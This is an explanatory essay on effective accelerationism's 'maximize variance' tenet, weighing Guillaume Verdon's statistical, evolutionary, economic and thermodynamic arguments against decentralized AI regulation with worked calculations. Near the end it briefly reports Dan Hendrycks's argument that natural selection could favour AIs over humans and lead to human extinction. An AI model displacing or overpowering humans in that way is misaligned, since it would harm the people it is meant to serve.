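# Maximize variance: effective accelerationism's case for many decentralized bets

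## What the tenet says and where it comes from

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its adherents believe that technological growth, above all in artificial intelligence, should go faster and that no central authority should hold it back. They also believe that a civilization should find out which technologies, companies and institutions are good by having many people run separate and widely different experiments, with nobody at the top narrowing the range of what others may try. "Maximize variance" summarizes this view, since variance is a statistical measure of how widely results spread.

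### The movement and its founders

The best-known founder of e/acc is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then started Extropic, a company that designs computing hardware for AI. Until the end of 2023 he wrote about e/acc only as "Beff Jezos", a pun on Jeff Bezos's name. *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), Nadia Asparouhova's article in The New Atlantis, traces the movement to late-night voice discussions early in the pandemic about where the world was going. The participants were a handful of pseudonymous Twitter users, many of them frustrated engineers at large technology companies. In May 2022 Jezos announced the result in a tweet, which he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". The same month, four pseudonymous accounts, including Jezos and a co-founder who goes by "bayeslord", published their first newsletter post.

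The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, whose leading figure, the British philosopher Nick Land, described capitalism as an autonomous force that is remaking society and could break through its own limits if it ran faster. Verdon and his friends drew in particular on Land's idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. Verdon still held this view in July 2026, when he called himself "Landian" on this point in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold. The e/acc founders are much more optimistic than Land about where capitalism is taking society.

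Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Verdon, after its reporters matched recordings of Verdon's talks with Jezos's voice on Twitter and went through company filings. By then the account had passed 50,000 followers, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their profiles. Verdon objected strongly, for reasons connected to the tenet. He explained that month in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* that he had opened the anonymous account because having to answer for every remark was narrowing what he allowed himself to think. He saw the same narrowing in how people ran companies and did AI research, and he described e/acc as a reaction to it.

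The tweets are a poor guide to the doctrine. Verdon said on Manifold that he deliberately took the position furthest from the prevailing one because Twitter rewarded extremes, and that Jezos was an "instrumental character" for that purpose. He argues with some care in the longer texts and interviews. He also does not speak for everyone who uses the label, as Studio Dirt counted at least seven sub-labels within e/acc.

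### The note of July 2022

The nearest thing to a founding document is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord published on Substack on July 10, 2022. Verdon has said that he wrote it in his last two weeks of free time before Extropic took up his time. It reads as though it was written quickly, as a series of short points, many only one sentence long.

Jezos and bayeslord begin with physics. They claim that life arose because matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (the part of a system's energy that can do work), an idea they take from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation. They treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as later forms of the same process. They describe states and companies as "meta-organisms", wholes made up of many agents, and say markets move resources toward the ones useful to the civilization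 around them.

Jezos and bayeslord's tenet is that "higher variance marketplaces and competition are better at identifying and capitalizing on utility" than top-down optimal control. Optimal control is an engineering term for working out the best inputs to steer a system toward a chosen target. Applied to a society, it means planners adjust the rules to produce a result they have picked in advance. Jezos and bayeslord argue that markets are better by appealing to a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher that ties the speed of natural selection to the variance in fitness.

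Effective accelerationists draw a political conclusion from this comparison and two further claims. The first is that regulation suppresses variance, because authorities find a uniform society easier to steer. A heavily regulated technology then develops along fewer lines and reaches its more useful forms later. The second is that freedom to experiment keeps a civilization adaptable. A static order may hold its own for a while, but an adaptive one eventually starts to outperform it. They conclude that the market should be left to discover what a new technology is good for.

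They want variance in everything, including government. In a side remark, they imagine an archipelago of "network states", the investor Balaji Srinivasan's idea of communities that form online and then govern themselves. Each would have its own system of government and compete with the others for members and money until a few workable models remained. Variance here is a means of finding those models. Competition eliminates most of the experiments, so people must keep starting new ones.

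"Maximize variance" goes further than the note, where Jezos and bayeslord write of "maintaining" variance and of encouraging it. Someone who wants to maintain variance can accept some prohibitions if enough different attempts continue, but someone who wants to maximize it can accept hardly any, since every prohibition removes something that somebody might have tried. Verdon came closest to the stronger version when he told Fridman that he wanted to "explode the variance", but he was talking about ways of building AI hardware, where he thought too much depended on a few suppliers.

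The tenet has remained central to his thinking. He told Fridman in December 2023 that "maintaining variance ensures that the system is adaptive". On Manifold in July 2026, he accused people who fear AI of wanting to feel in control, and warned that "by killing variance, you're killing exploration". He was borrowing computer science's distinction between exploration and exploitation. A program that has to choose repeatedly among options can exploit the best one found so far or explore others that may turn out better. If it only exploits, it can't discover better options.

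Verdon said in 2026 that he had once favoured pure decentralization but now thought some balance was right. He argued that people at the top of a society should exert very little control over it because very little information about it reaches them. His model was the Federal Reserve, which he described as making one choice for the whole economy and leaving the rest to companies. He could imagine some regulation of AI like this, but he thought nothing on offer at the time had the right scope.

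### What the tenet opposes

A pause in AI development is the clearest case, because a single decision would stop every project at once. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to halt work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field. Asparouhova reads e/acc partly as a response to this mood, in which technologists, strangely, worried aloud about their own work. Verdon made a more practical objection on Manifold, arguing that even if the United States and China agreed to pause, both would carry on in secret because they had too much to gain.

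Licensing is milder than a pause, but it requires developers to get permission before building a powerful model. An authority therefore decides in advance which experiments may happen, which the tenet condemns. In 2026, Verdon held that "no regulation is best" until people understand how the technology works, which rules out licensing. He also opposes restrictions on who may own AI chips, and would like a right to computing power similar to Americans' constitutional right to bear arms.

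Limits on open models, which anyone can download, run and modify, would reduce the number of people who can experiment. Verdon described research to Fridman as a search over a large space of possible designs, in which more searchers cover more ground, and he wanted every graduate student and every kid in a basement to be among them. In his view, open models also keep the market leader from getting too far ahead.

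That second job matters to him because he fears control of AI by a few companies as much as he fears control by a government. He demands a "separation of AI and state" to keep the two from forming a state-backed cartel. He suspects that large companies may even welcome heavy rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. His example of concentrated control in 2023 was OpenAI, where a couple of board members had just come close to bringing down the whole organization. In 2026 it was Anthropic and its dispute with the US administration over its Mythos model. He said nobody would have been discussing the dispute if OpenAI and xAI had owned models of the same class.

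So the tenet differs from a general defence of business. It also fits a little awkwardly with the free market that is supposed to deliver variance, because markets produce monopolies too. Fridman asked Verdon what would happen if one company made a great leap, kept the method secret and pulled far ahead of its competitors. Verdon replied that he doubted there would be a sudden takeoff and expected one long exponential instead. He thought the world would avoid a runaway leader if open models did not trail too far behind the best closed ones, which he said e/acc was fighting to bring about. His answer depends on a forecast and on a condition that nobody can guarantee. If progress turns out to be sudden, or open models fall far behind, someone who cares about variance has a reason to want the state to step in.

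The founders do not reject safety work itself. Bayeslord has called reliability engineering "valuable work" and complained about tweets that claim otherwise. Fridman read Verdon four recommendations from a group of worried AI researchers. Verdon had already suggested one of them himself, that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expected outside auditors to appear without any law, because customers would want proof that a product was reliable. He thought that spending a fixed third of research budgets on safety was arbitrary. He did not address the remaining proposal, compulsory safety measures once a company finds dangerous capabilities in a model, but he said that markets reach reliability more efficiently than heavy-handed regulation does. His answers fairly consistently favor liability, which applies after harm and leaves everyone free to begin, over mandates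 that change what people may do from the start.

### Two senses of variance

Verdon uses "variance" for two different quantities, and his arguments shift between them. The first is uncertainty about how one thing will turn out. On Manifold, he imagined a water bottle at the edge of a table, which an anxious person wants to move to "kill the variance about the future". The second is the differences among many simultaneous attempts, which is what he meant later in the same conversation when he praised free markets for putting "many walkers in the landscape of ideas".

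*Variance between projects* is how widely the results of separate experiments differ from one another. *Variance of the whole* is how widely the outcome for civilization could differ from what people expect. The case for e/acc depends on a great deal of variance between projects, while the people Verdon calls doomers fear variance of the whole. A small calculation shows that the two need not rise and fall together.

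Take 100 research projects of equal size. Each has an uncertain result with a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation being the square root of the variance and a rough measure of how far a result typically lands from its expected value. Any one project could easily finish 10 points above or below expectation. Civilization gets the average of all hundred. Suppose also that the projects are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no hint about the result of another. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of the results has a variance of 100 × 10², or 10,000. Taking the average divides the sum by 100 and its variance by 100², which is also 10,000:

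variance of the average = (100 × 10²) / 100² = 1

The standard deviation of the average is therefore 1, a tenth of each project's. Averaging *n* projects divides the standard deviation by the square root of *n*.

If a central authority instead chooses one plan for all hundred teams, and they all get the same result, the variance between projects falls to zero. But their average now varies as much as the single plan does, with a standard deviation of 10, which is ten times that of the independent teams' average. Even if the independent teams each took twice the risk, with a standard deviation of 20, their average would have a standard deviation of only 2. This part of the tenet is sound, and Verdon was describing it when he said that species carry genetic variance because "we're hedging our bets".

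The hedge depends on the projects being independent, though, and even a small correlation weakens it a lot. If every pair of projects has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the average rises from 1 to about 3.3, and it never drops below about 3.2, however many projects are added. The AI hardware supply chain, which Verdon himself complains about, is an example. Nvidia dominates the design of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan is the main manufacturer, and ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. An interruption at any one link would hit every AI company that relies on this chain, so a hundred such companies are not a hundred independent bets.

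The calculation also assumes that one project's loss doesn't affect the others. Among a hundred projects, one that finishes 30 points below expectation lowers the average by 0.3, which a civilization would barely notice. But if one failed project could ruin the other ninety-nine, the average of their separate results would no longer describe the overall outcome, and each new project would increase the risk of ruining them all.

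## Why many separate experiments should outperform central control

Effective accelerationists argue that separate experiments help a civilization improve faster because it can keep the best of what it tries and drop the rest, whereas averaging the results of many projects only makes its fortunes steadier. They base this argument on evolution and computer search. They also give two reasons why a central authority could not do the job itself.

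### Selection needs differences

Fisher published the theorem that Jezos and bayeslord rely on, the fundamental theorem of natural selection, in 1930. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it leaves. Fisher's theorem is that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. For organisms that reproduce in separate generations, the rise per generation is:

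rise in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

Suppose a population has two equally common types that breed true, one leaving 1.0 offspring and the other 1.2. The mean is 1.1 and each type is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.1², or 0.01. Selection raises the mean by the variance divided by the mean, which is 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, in a generation. If the types instead leave 0.8 and 1.4 offspring, the mean is still 1.1, but the variance is 0.3², or 0.09, and the rise is about 0.082. Selection works nine times as fast on the second population, although its average member is no better and its worst members are much worse.

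Only additive genetic variance counts. This is the variance that comes from the separate effects of genes, which offspring reliably inherit. Luck and good soil also make organisms differ, but offspring don't inherit those differences. If two-thirds of the variance in the second population came from luck, the rise would be only 0.03/1.1, or about 0.027.

A market therefore needs an equivalent of inheritance, so that when a company succeeds because of a good method, the method spreads. The company may grow and keep using it, engineers may take it to new employers, or rivals may imitate it. If the company succeeded because a competitor's factory burned down, there is no method to pass on. Open models help because anyone can build on what worked, while trade secrets make successful methods harder to copy.

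Selection also uses up the variance it works on. After ten generations, the fitter type makes up 99.6 percent of the second population, and the rise per generation has fallen below 0.001. Further gains need a source of new differences, so Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, added a term for fresh mutations to Fisher's model, among other extensions. Estimates of usable variance in nature vary widely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Origin of Additive Genetic Variance Driven by Positive Selection*, cite studies of wild populations that found virtually no heritable variation in traits important to fitness. But Bonnet, Morrissey and De Villemereuil (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, found that the genetic variance in fitness was often substantial, and on average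 twice as high as earlier estimates.

Liu and colleagues also tested one way of renewing the variety that selection removes. They crossed two yeast strains that had adapted separately and measured more than 400 traits in about 1,000 of the offspring. The traits that mattered most in evolution tended to be the most heritable. This is encouraging for e/acc because it suggests that groups that develop apart and later mix can restore that variety.

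The theorem has a third limit, which biologists missed for forty years. They took Fisher to be describing the whole change in average fitness, and could prove his result only under special conditions. *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (Price, 1972) gave the now-standard reading, that Fisher meant only the part of the change that natural selection causes. *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995) counts this among Price's three lasting contributions to the field. Fisher assigned the rest of the change to the environment, in which he included climate, crowding, other species and even interactions between genes. Selection adapts a species to conditions "that existed an instant earlier", and the conditions then change. Price concluded that average fitness, measured by any fixed standard, is about as likely to fall as to rise.

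Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, measured genetic and environmental changes in the fitness of partridge pea, a wild annual legume, at three sites in Minnesota and Iowa. They defined fitness as the number of seeds produced per seed planted. To separate genetic change from the effects of a good or bad year, they planted offspring next to a fresh batch of seed from the parents' generation, so that both grew in the same weather. They detected a genetic increase in average fitness in all six comparisons between generations. Differences between years generally had larger effects, but the genetic gains often offset a good part of the loss when conditions got worse.

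A company's environment includes other companies, so an improvement at one makes it harder for its rivals to compete. All of them can keep adapting without any becoming more profitable. Fisher's theorem therefore gives stronger support to Verdon's claim that variance keeps a civilization adaptable than to any promise of progress. It also doesn't show whether the fittest companies are the most useful. Slot machines and TikTok have done very well in competitive markets, yet on Manifold, Verdon gave both as examples of what goes wrong when people maximize pleasure.

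The theorem also gives no reason to prefer markets over planners. On Manifold, Verdon praised large companies that model how a crop's genes affect its traits and then breed for the traits they want. A breeder is a central authority, and variance speeds up selection under a breeder's control just as it does in the wild.

### Many walkers

Verdon's "many walkers in the landscape of ideas" come from optimization theory. Height in the landscape represents how good a design is, and each walker sees only the ground nearby. A single walker who always climbs will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a higher one lies beyond the next valley. Walkers who start in different places end up on different hills, and those on lower hills can then move to the highest one found.

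The gain from choosing the best of many projects is easy to calculate if their quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). On average, the best of 10 projects is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. If the standard deviation is 10 points, those gains are about 15 and 25 points.

Ten times as many projects thus add only 10 points. Doubling the standard deviation to 20 adds more, since the best of just ten projects then lies about 31 points above the mean. This is a good reason to want projects that differ widely, not just a large number of them. It can even justify projects that are worse on average. If wilder ideas double the standard deviation but lower the mean by 20 points, the best of a hundred wild projects still beats the best of a hundred cautious ones by about 5 points.

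On Manifold, Verdon described discovery as a Poisson process, in which great ideas arrive at random but at a steady average rate per mind. If one researcher has a great idea every hundred years on average, a hundred researchers will together have about one a year. More minds, human or artificial, should then mean faster progress, provided they don't keep having the same idea.

These gains shrink quickly when people cannot tell which project is best. If they choose by a measure that has a correlation of 0.5 with real quality, their pick from a hundred projects will be on average only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. They would do better by correctly picking the best of ten. The gains also shrink when projects are similar. If every pair of projects has a correlation of 0.5, the best of a hundred will be on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of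 16 independent projects. A hundred start-ups that all adapt the same AI model might be this similar.

Searchers also have to be able to drop the losers, as the trade-off between exploration and exploitation makes clear. Suppose a familiar method earns 6 points a year. A new method has a one-in-four chance of earning 10 points a year and otherwise earns 2, so its average is 4 and it looks like a bad bet. But someone with ten years ahead can try it for one year and go back if it fails. A success gains 4 points a year for ten years, while a failure costs 4 points once. The average gain over ten years is:

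(1/4 × 4 × 10) − (3/4 × 4) = 10 − 3 = 7 points

Most of the value of exploring comes from being able to stop an experiment that fails. If going back were impossible, a failure would lose 4 points in each of the ten years, and the same experiment would lose 20 points on average.

Markets may also explore too little. A company that tries something new bears the whole cost of a failure, while its rivals can copy a success, so each has a reason to let the others go first. Verdon said on Manifold that "some people have to do it", whether or not attempts like his unconventional computing hardware succeed. Civilization does need people to make such attempts, but an investor may reasonably prefer to leave them to others. Governments pay for basic research partly for this reason.

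### What a central controller cannot know

Verdon argues that no central authority could know enough to organize all this exploration well. A government could, for example, commission a hundred different designs, test them and copy the winner. But however intelligent a central authority is, he argued on Manifold, it receives a limited number of samples of the world and has a limited capacity to process information.

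Jezos and bayeslord argue in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that central planners use simple models that capture only the first- or second-order effects of an intervention. Planners also observe only part of society, and information loses accuracy as it travels up a hierarchy. Jezos and bayeslord think that even total surveillance would not let planners predict a society, because any model simple enough for people to understand would be too simple to do so.

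They also call society chaotic, so small errors in a forecast grow exponentially. If an error doubles every month, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the useful forecast by only about ten months, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Verdon made the same point on the Lex Fridman Podcast when he declined to estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone. He still forecast that civilization will tend to grow, because he thinks the laws of physics support it.

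The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that much of what a planner needs to know is temporary and local, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and rarely reaches a statistical office. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

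Hayek's argument is better than the one from chaos. Chaos spoils entrepreneurs' forecasts as well as planners', and a controller who can observe and correct does not always need a long forecast, just as a thermostat keeps a house warm without predicting the weather. Hayek explains why people on the spot will often notice and correct a mistake sooner than distant planners could. But his argument needs prices that include all the important costs, and the price of steel leaves out the damage from a mill's smoke unless the mill has to pay for it. The argument also works best against planners who want to find the best use of everything. Forbidding one known harm takes much less knowledge, and governments were able to ban lead in gasoline without understanding the whole economy.

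### Corruption at the top

Even a planner who knew enough might be corrupt. Jezos and bayeslord warn in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that top-down control cannot tolerate the corruption of a "root node", the top of a hierarchy, which controls everything below it. Verdon thinks concentrating power makes corruption more likely and more damaging. On Manifold he called concentrated power "a magnet for power-seeking parasites". He argued that in a decentralized system, the other parts can outgrow one that fails.

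On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared this to error correction in quantum computing, his former field. Quantum bits, or qubits, are so fragile that stray radiation can ruin the information in them. Engineers spread the information across many qubits so no single one holds it. A fault in one qubit disturbs its relations with the others, so the computer can find and repair the damage without reading the protected information.

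A simpler version in ordinary computing is to store three copies of a bit and use the majority value. If each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if each copy has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 65 percent of the time. The extra copies may also help very little if one accident can damage all three.

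The analogy is a good argument for dispersing power but a poor one for variance, because the three copies are identical and the vote is meant to remove any difference between them. Variety does become useful, though, when identical parts would share a weakness. A quantum computer also has a common code and a control system that locates and corrects faults, so its political equivalent would need courts and enforceable rules. And a majority vote cannot protect anyone from harm that a single corrupted node can do alone.

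### Evidence from companies and contests

Verdon's own evidence comes mostly from business. On Manifold he contrasted San Francisco's start-up culture, which encourages variance and earns huge returns from a few extreme successes, with the culture of Berkeley, where many people worry about AI. He called this a kind of A/B test, in which two groups get different versions of something. He also argued that companies adapt better than governments because badly run companies go out of business, while badly run governments are hard to remove.

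Survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted, weakens this evidence. Suppose investors put $1 million into each of 1,000 start-ups. Ten return $100 million each and the other 990 lose everything. Anyone who studies only the ten survivors will see a hundredfold return, but the investors as a group got back only the $1 billion they put in. The comparison with governments has the same flaw, because failed companies, unlike most failed governments, disappear from view.

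Verdon's A/B test has other problems. Founders choose to move to San Francisco, whereas a proper test would assign people to the two groups at random. By his own account, the Berkeley school of thought also gave rise to Anthropic and, to some extent, OpenAI, two of the most successful start-ups of their time.

Software contests allow a better test. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analyzed 9,661 contests on the platform TopCoder, where programmers compete to solve the same problem and receive an objective score. They compared contests with more and fewer competitors, and treated a problem as more uncertain if its solution drew on several fields of knowledge. Extra competitors reduced everyone's incentive to try hard, since each had less chance of winning, but made it more likely that somebody would find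 an exceptional solution. The second effect outweighed the first only on the more uncertain problems, where adding competitors improved overall performance.

This supports the part of Verdon's argument that most needs support, because nobody knows in advance which approach to a new technology will work best. However, the contests suited parallel search unusually well, because organizers could identify the winner by score and a bad program harmed nobody. TopCoder's organizers also set the problems and the scoring rules, so the many participants were searching within a centrally set framework.

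### How much central control Verdon accepts

Verdon has moved some way toward a balance between centralization and decentralization, which he accepted on Manifold in 2026. This may be a smaller change than it sounds, because he had already said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that the best mix "is always somewhere in the middle". In 2026 he argued that control should be limited because few bits of information reach the top of a society, so few should come back down as orders.

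A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. An authority that sets a single interest rate at one of eight levels sends down at most three bits, while one that approves or rejects each of a thousand AI models could send down up to a thousand. Verdon can accept a few broad decisions like setting a rate. But the Federal Reserve, his model for such decisions, also supervises individual banks and tests whether the largest could survive a severe recession.

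The number of bits in an order measures how detailed it is, which has little to do with how much it forbids. An order to pause all advanced AI development, for example, takes only one bit. Verdon answers that enforcing it would take far more bits, because the authorities would have to control "every ounce of compute" and everyone trying to build a computer in a basement. How much they would have to control depends on what it takes to build the AI. If it takes an enormous data center, inspectors would have only a few buildings to watch.

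## The thermodynamic argument and what it supports

Jezos and bayeslord derive their whole doctrine, including the case for variance, from thermodynamics, the physics of heat, energy and entropy. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of matter would look the same from outside. Total entropy tends to rise.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts with matter continually driven by an outside source of energy, such as the Sun. It claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which this matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. On this account, life arose and evolved because living things do this well, and more copies of them do it faster. Intelligence and markets continue the process by finding resources and using them, so the paper concludes that people should help it along and follow the "will of the universe" toward larger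 and smarter civilizations.

### What the physics shows

The theorem behind the word "exponentially" is the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares a process with the same process run backwards, like a film in reverse. For matter whose surroundings stay at a steady temperature:

probability of the path / probability of its reverse = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

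Here *Q* is the heat that the path releases into the surroundings, *T* is the absolute temperature, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A path that releases 10 *kT* of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

Verdon claimed on the Lex Fridman Podcast that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely". The theorem doesn't show this, because it compares a path only with its reverse. Suppose one path has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and releases 10 *kT*, while another has a one-in-two chance and releases 1 *kT*. The first is much harder to undo, but the second is 500,000 times as likely to happen.

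England set out his hypothesis of dissipative adaptation in 2015 to try to close this gap. Absorbed energy can push matter over a barrier that it would rarely cross by chance. If the matter then sheds the energy as heat, it can't easily go back. Such changes accumulate, so the matter tends to end up in shapes reached by absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy. One of his examples is a solution of molecules that stack into fibers. Shaking breaks the fibers and creates more ends to grow from, which helps a kind that snaps easily compete with a kind that normally grows faster.

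In England's equation, the likelihood of a structure also depends on how much energy it contains and how easily the matter can reach it. Absorbed energy alone determines which structure is more likely only when the structures are equal in both respects. England assumed that large systems have many such structures, but he called the assumption speculative and wanted people to test it case by case. The hypothesis is also about the energy a structure absorbed while it formed, and a structure that absorbed a lot then may absorb very little afterwards.

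His better-known result concerns living things directly. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived the least heat that anything must release in order to copy itself. If each member of a population makes copies at a rate *g* and decays at a rate *δ*, then:

Δ*q*/*kT* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*)

Δ*q* is the heat that one act of copying releases into the surroundings. Δ*s* is the change in the system's internal entropy, in units of *k*, as loose ingredients become a new replicator and its by-products. The left side is therefore the total entropy that copying produces. The right side is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the growth rate to the decay rate, which rises if the replicator multiplies faster or lasts longer.

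In the preprint *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), England estimates that an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole. The reaction that builds it releases about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so copying it at the same speed would have to release at least 16, which is more than the same reaction can supply.

Growth and durability require a minimum amount of heat dissipation, but dissipating more doesn't guarantee more of either, because the extra energy may be wasted. In *Biology and nonequilibrium*, Ruelle (2015) wrote only that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the "potential" to grow faster.

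Even the minimum may have little relevance to real organisms. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) pointed out that England defined decay as a replicator turning back into exactly the ingredients it came from. Thermodynamics ties every reaction to its reverse, so if replicators mostly broke down this way on their own, they would also mostly form on their own, with no parent to copy. Real organisms instead die and rot, a process that has no fixed relation to growth.

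England estimated that *E. coli* bacteria give off at most about six times the minimum heat, according to MIT News. But he based the minimum on the tiny chance that all the protein bonds in a cell would break spontaneously. When Kolchinsky instead used the rate at which the bacteria actually die, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the minimum fell to 7.6 *kT*, less than a cell dissipates when it splits one molecule of ATP, its fuel. A dividing bacterium gives off over 40 billion times that minimum.

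More dissipation doesn't reliably make living things work better, either. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, modeled kinesin, a molecule that carries cargo inside cells. It was most efficient with an intermediate supply of fuel, and adding more made it dissipate more but work less efficiently. They also modeled a chemical clock, which was most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

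No theorem supports the step from cells to markets. Natural selection favors organisms that leave more offspring, and sometimes they do so by using less energy. Markets often favor thrift too. Verdon's company is trying to build chips that get 10,000 times more intelligence out of each watt. On Manifold he said he wants civilization to have more watts and more intelligence per watt, because their product is its total intelligence, which he called "the ultimate good". This goal is different from producing entropy, and more sensible.

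### Energy and persistence as measures of progress

Effective accelerationists measure progress by the free energy that a civilization captures and uses, and they track it on the Kardashev scale. A Type I civilization uses as much power as Earth receives in sunlight, Type II uses the full output of the Sun, and Type III uses that of a galaxy. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts and would need nearly 9,000 times as much to reach Type I, which would take about 460 years at 2 percent growth a year. Verdon's career advice on Manifold was to find the work that would do most to move civilization up the scale.

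In the same interview, he based his argument mainly on persistence. He argued that every system adapts to keep existing, which requires it to predict its surroundings and avoid nasty surprises. As its surroundings become more complex, it must become smarter, which takes more energy. He said he was trying to maximize civilization's "coherence time", or how long it holds together. Much of this comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free energy principle describes living things as keeping surprise low. Verdon said he had teamed up with people from Friston's lab to turn the ideas into formal papers.

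"Free energy" means two different things here. Friston's free energy is a statistical quantity, an upper limit on how surprising a system's sensations are given its model of the world. Organisms in his theory *minimize* it. Verdon wants to *maximize* the capture of the free energy in fuel and sunlight. The two goals often go together, since an animal that predicts well finds more food, but they can also conflict. Granite outlasts every animal, and a dry seed can last for centuries by using almost no energy.

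Persistence is still the better goal of the two, because most people want their civilization to last. But Verdon's opponents can also appeal to it, because someone who wants a civilization to last may accept slower growth to lower the risk of ruin.

### From what happens to what is good

Even if the universe favored energy-hungry civilizations, people would not have to favor them too. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that claims about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the same point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should nourish younger living things.

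Verdon thinks the usual alternative, judging outcomes by pleasure and pain, is worse. On Manifold he described pleasure and pain as the body's estimate of its chances of persisting. Pain warns an animal that it might die, but the estimate is noisy and biased, and a person can fool it with drugs. He would rather measure persistence directly, with quantities from physics. When people complain that this isn't human-centered enough, he compares them to those who yelled at Galileo for saying the Earth goes around the Sun.

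He has a fair complaint about pleasure as a goal, but he assumes what he needs to prove. Pain is a biased estimate of persistence only if persistence is what matters, and someone who thinks pain is bad in itself isn't using it to estimate anything. Nor does the fact that energy can be measured objectively make it a good goal, since physicists can also measure a civilization's mass, and that is no reason to increase it.

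Verdon himself doesn't seem to live by the measure. On Manifold he described a nightmare in which a world government uses a single AI to manufacture the public's consent to anything. "I would rather die than let that outcome happen," he said. He also expects such a government to hold back progress, but someone who would rather die than allow it cares about freedom for its own sake.

A more modest argument does work. If people want their civilization to last, they will probably need plenty of energy and knowledge, and the ability to adapt. This is practical advice that depends on what people want.

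### Why campaign for the inevitable?

Verdon called progress "inevitable" on Manifold and told Hsu that people don't have the power to stop it. That makes it hard to see why he needs a movement, or why he worries that frightened people will bring on a dark age. He answers that people can still decide not to "cause unnecessary suffering on the way there", so they could choose a less harmful route even if the outcome is certain.

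That is coherent, but he had said shortly before that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics. He therefore can't use his physical measure to decide which path is better. He has to care about suffering for some other reason, and he then can't dismiss it when other people use it to judge the outcome.

Verdon is more convincing when he says "accelerate or die", because that treats dying as a real possibility. A tendency across the universe wouldn't guarantee anything about one planet. If growth is only likely, it makes sense to campaign for it, but it also makes sense to campaign for a pause. To show that a pause would fail, Verdon has to rely on his practical argument that the United States and China would both cheat.

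### One winner or many

Thermodynamics also gives no clear reason to want variety. The OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" objected in July 2026 that dissipation may favor one dominant replicator. Competition for the same resources can produce one, because selection removes the variation it acts on. Many species can share a forest because they live in different ways, while an algal bloom can fill a lake with very few species, but both turn sunlight into heat.

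The Kardashev scale also does not measure how power is distributed. A single dictatorship that captured all the Sun's output would be a Type II civilization, and so would a thousand free societies that together captured the same amount.

Verdon answers this in his other arguments. He said on Manifold that a system that is too stiff "cracks" when its environment changes, so a uniform civilization would not last. He also argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that one massive intelligence controlling everything has never been the best arrangement. Companies and living things instead use layers of control, in which the lower layers handle details quickly and the upper ones check in less often. These are good points, but they come from evolution and control engineering rather than thermodynamics. Whether they hold also depends on how fast conditions change and how well the dominant replicator can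 adapt. If physics did guarantee variety, Verdon would have little reason to fear a single all-powerful AI as much as he does.

### Selection and the dog breeder

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, agrees with Verdon that AI development is an evolutionary process but draws the opposite conclusion. As Fridman summarized it on his podcast, Hendrycks argues that natural selection favors AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction.

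Verdon replied that people are doing the selecting. Companies keep running the AI models that customers find useful and drop the rest, much as people turned wolves into dogs by keeping the ones that suited them. He also thought humans working with AI would be a very strong combination, and he wasn't convinced that AI alone would displace it.

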